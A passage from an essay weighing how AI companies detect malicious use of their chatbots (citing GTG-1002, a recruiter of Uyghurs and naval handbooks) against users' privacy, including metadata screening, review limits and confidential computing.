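One reply is that a company can first check information such as the number and speed of requests or the links between accounts, without reading anybody's conversations, and let investigators read only the conversations of the few accounts that fail several tests. That might have caught GTG-1002, whose pace was so unusual. It would probably have missed the recruiter of Uyghurs, who wrote at the speed of an ordinary conversation and whose purpose was clear only from the content of the messages.

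Monitoring also protects people's privacy, since the targets in these cases included dissidents, religious leaders and ordinary phone users. But these are mostly not the people whose conversations the company reads. Customers can reasonably ask for limits in return, such as short storage times, a right of appeal, and published figures on how many accounts the company's staff review and how many of those turn out to be malicious.

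Stronger privacy would also make it harder for AI companies to detect malicious use. Apple and Meta already run some of their AI on systems meant to keep users' data secret even from the operator. If chatbots generally worked that way, a company could still count its customers' requests but not read them, so it would lose the evidence that identified both the naval handbooks and the recruiter.
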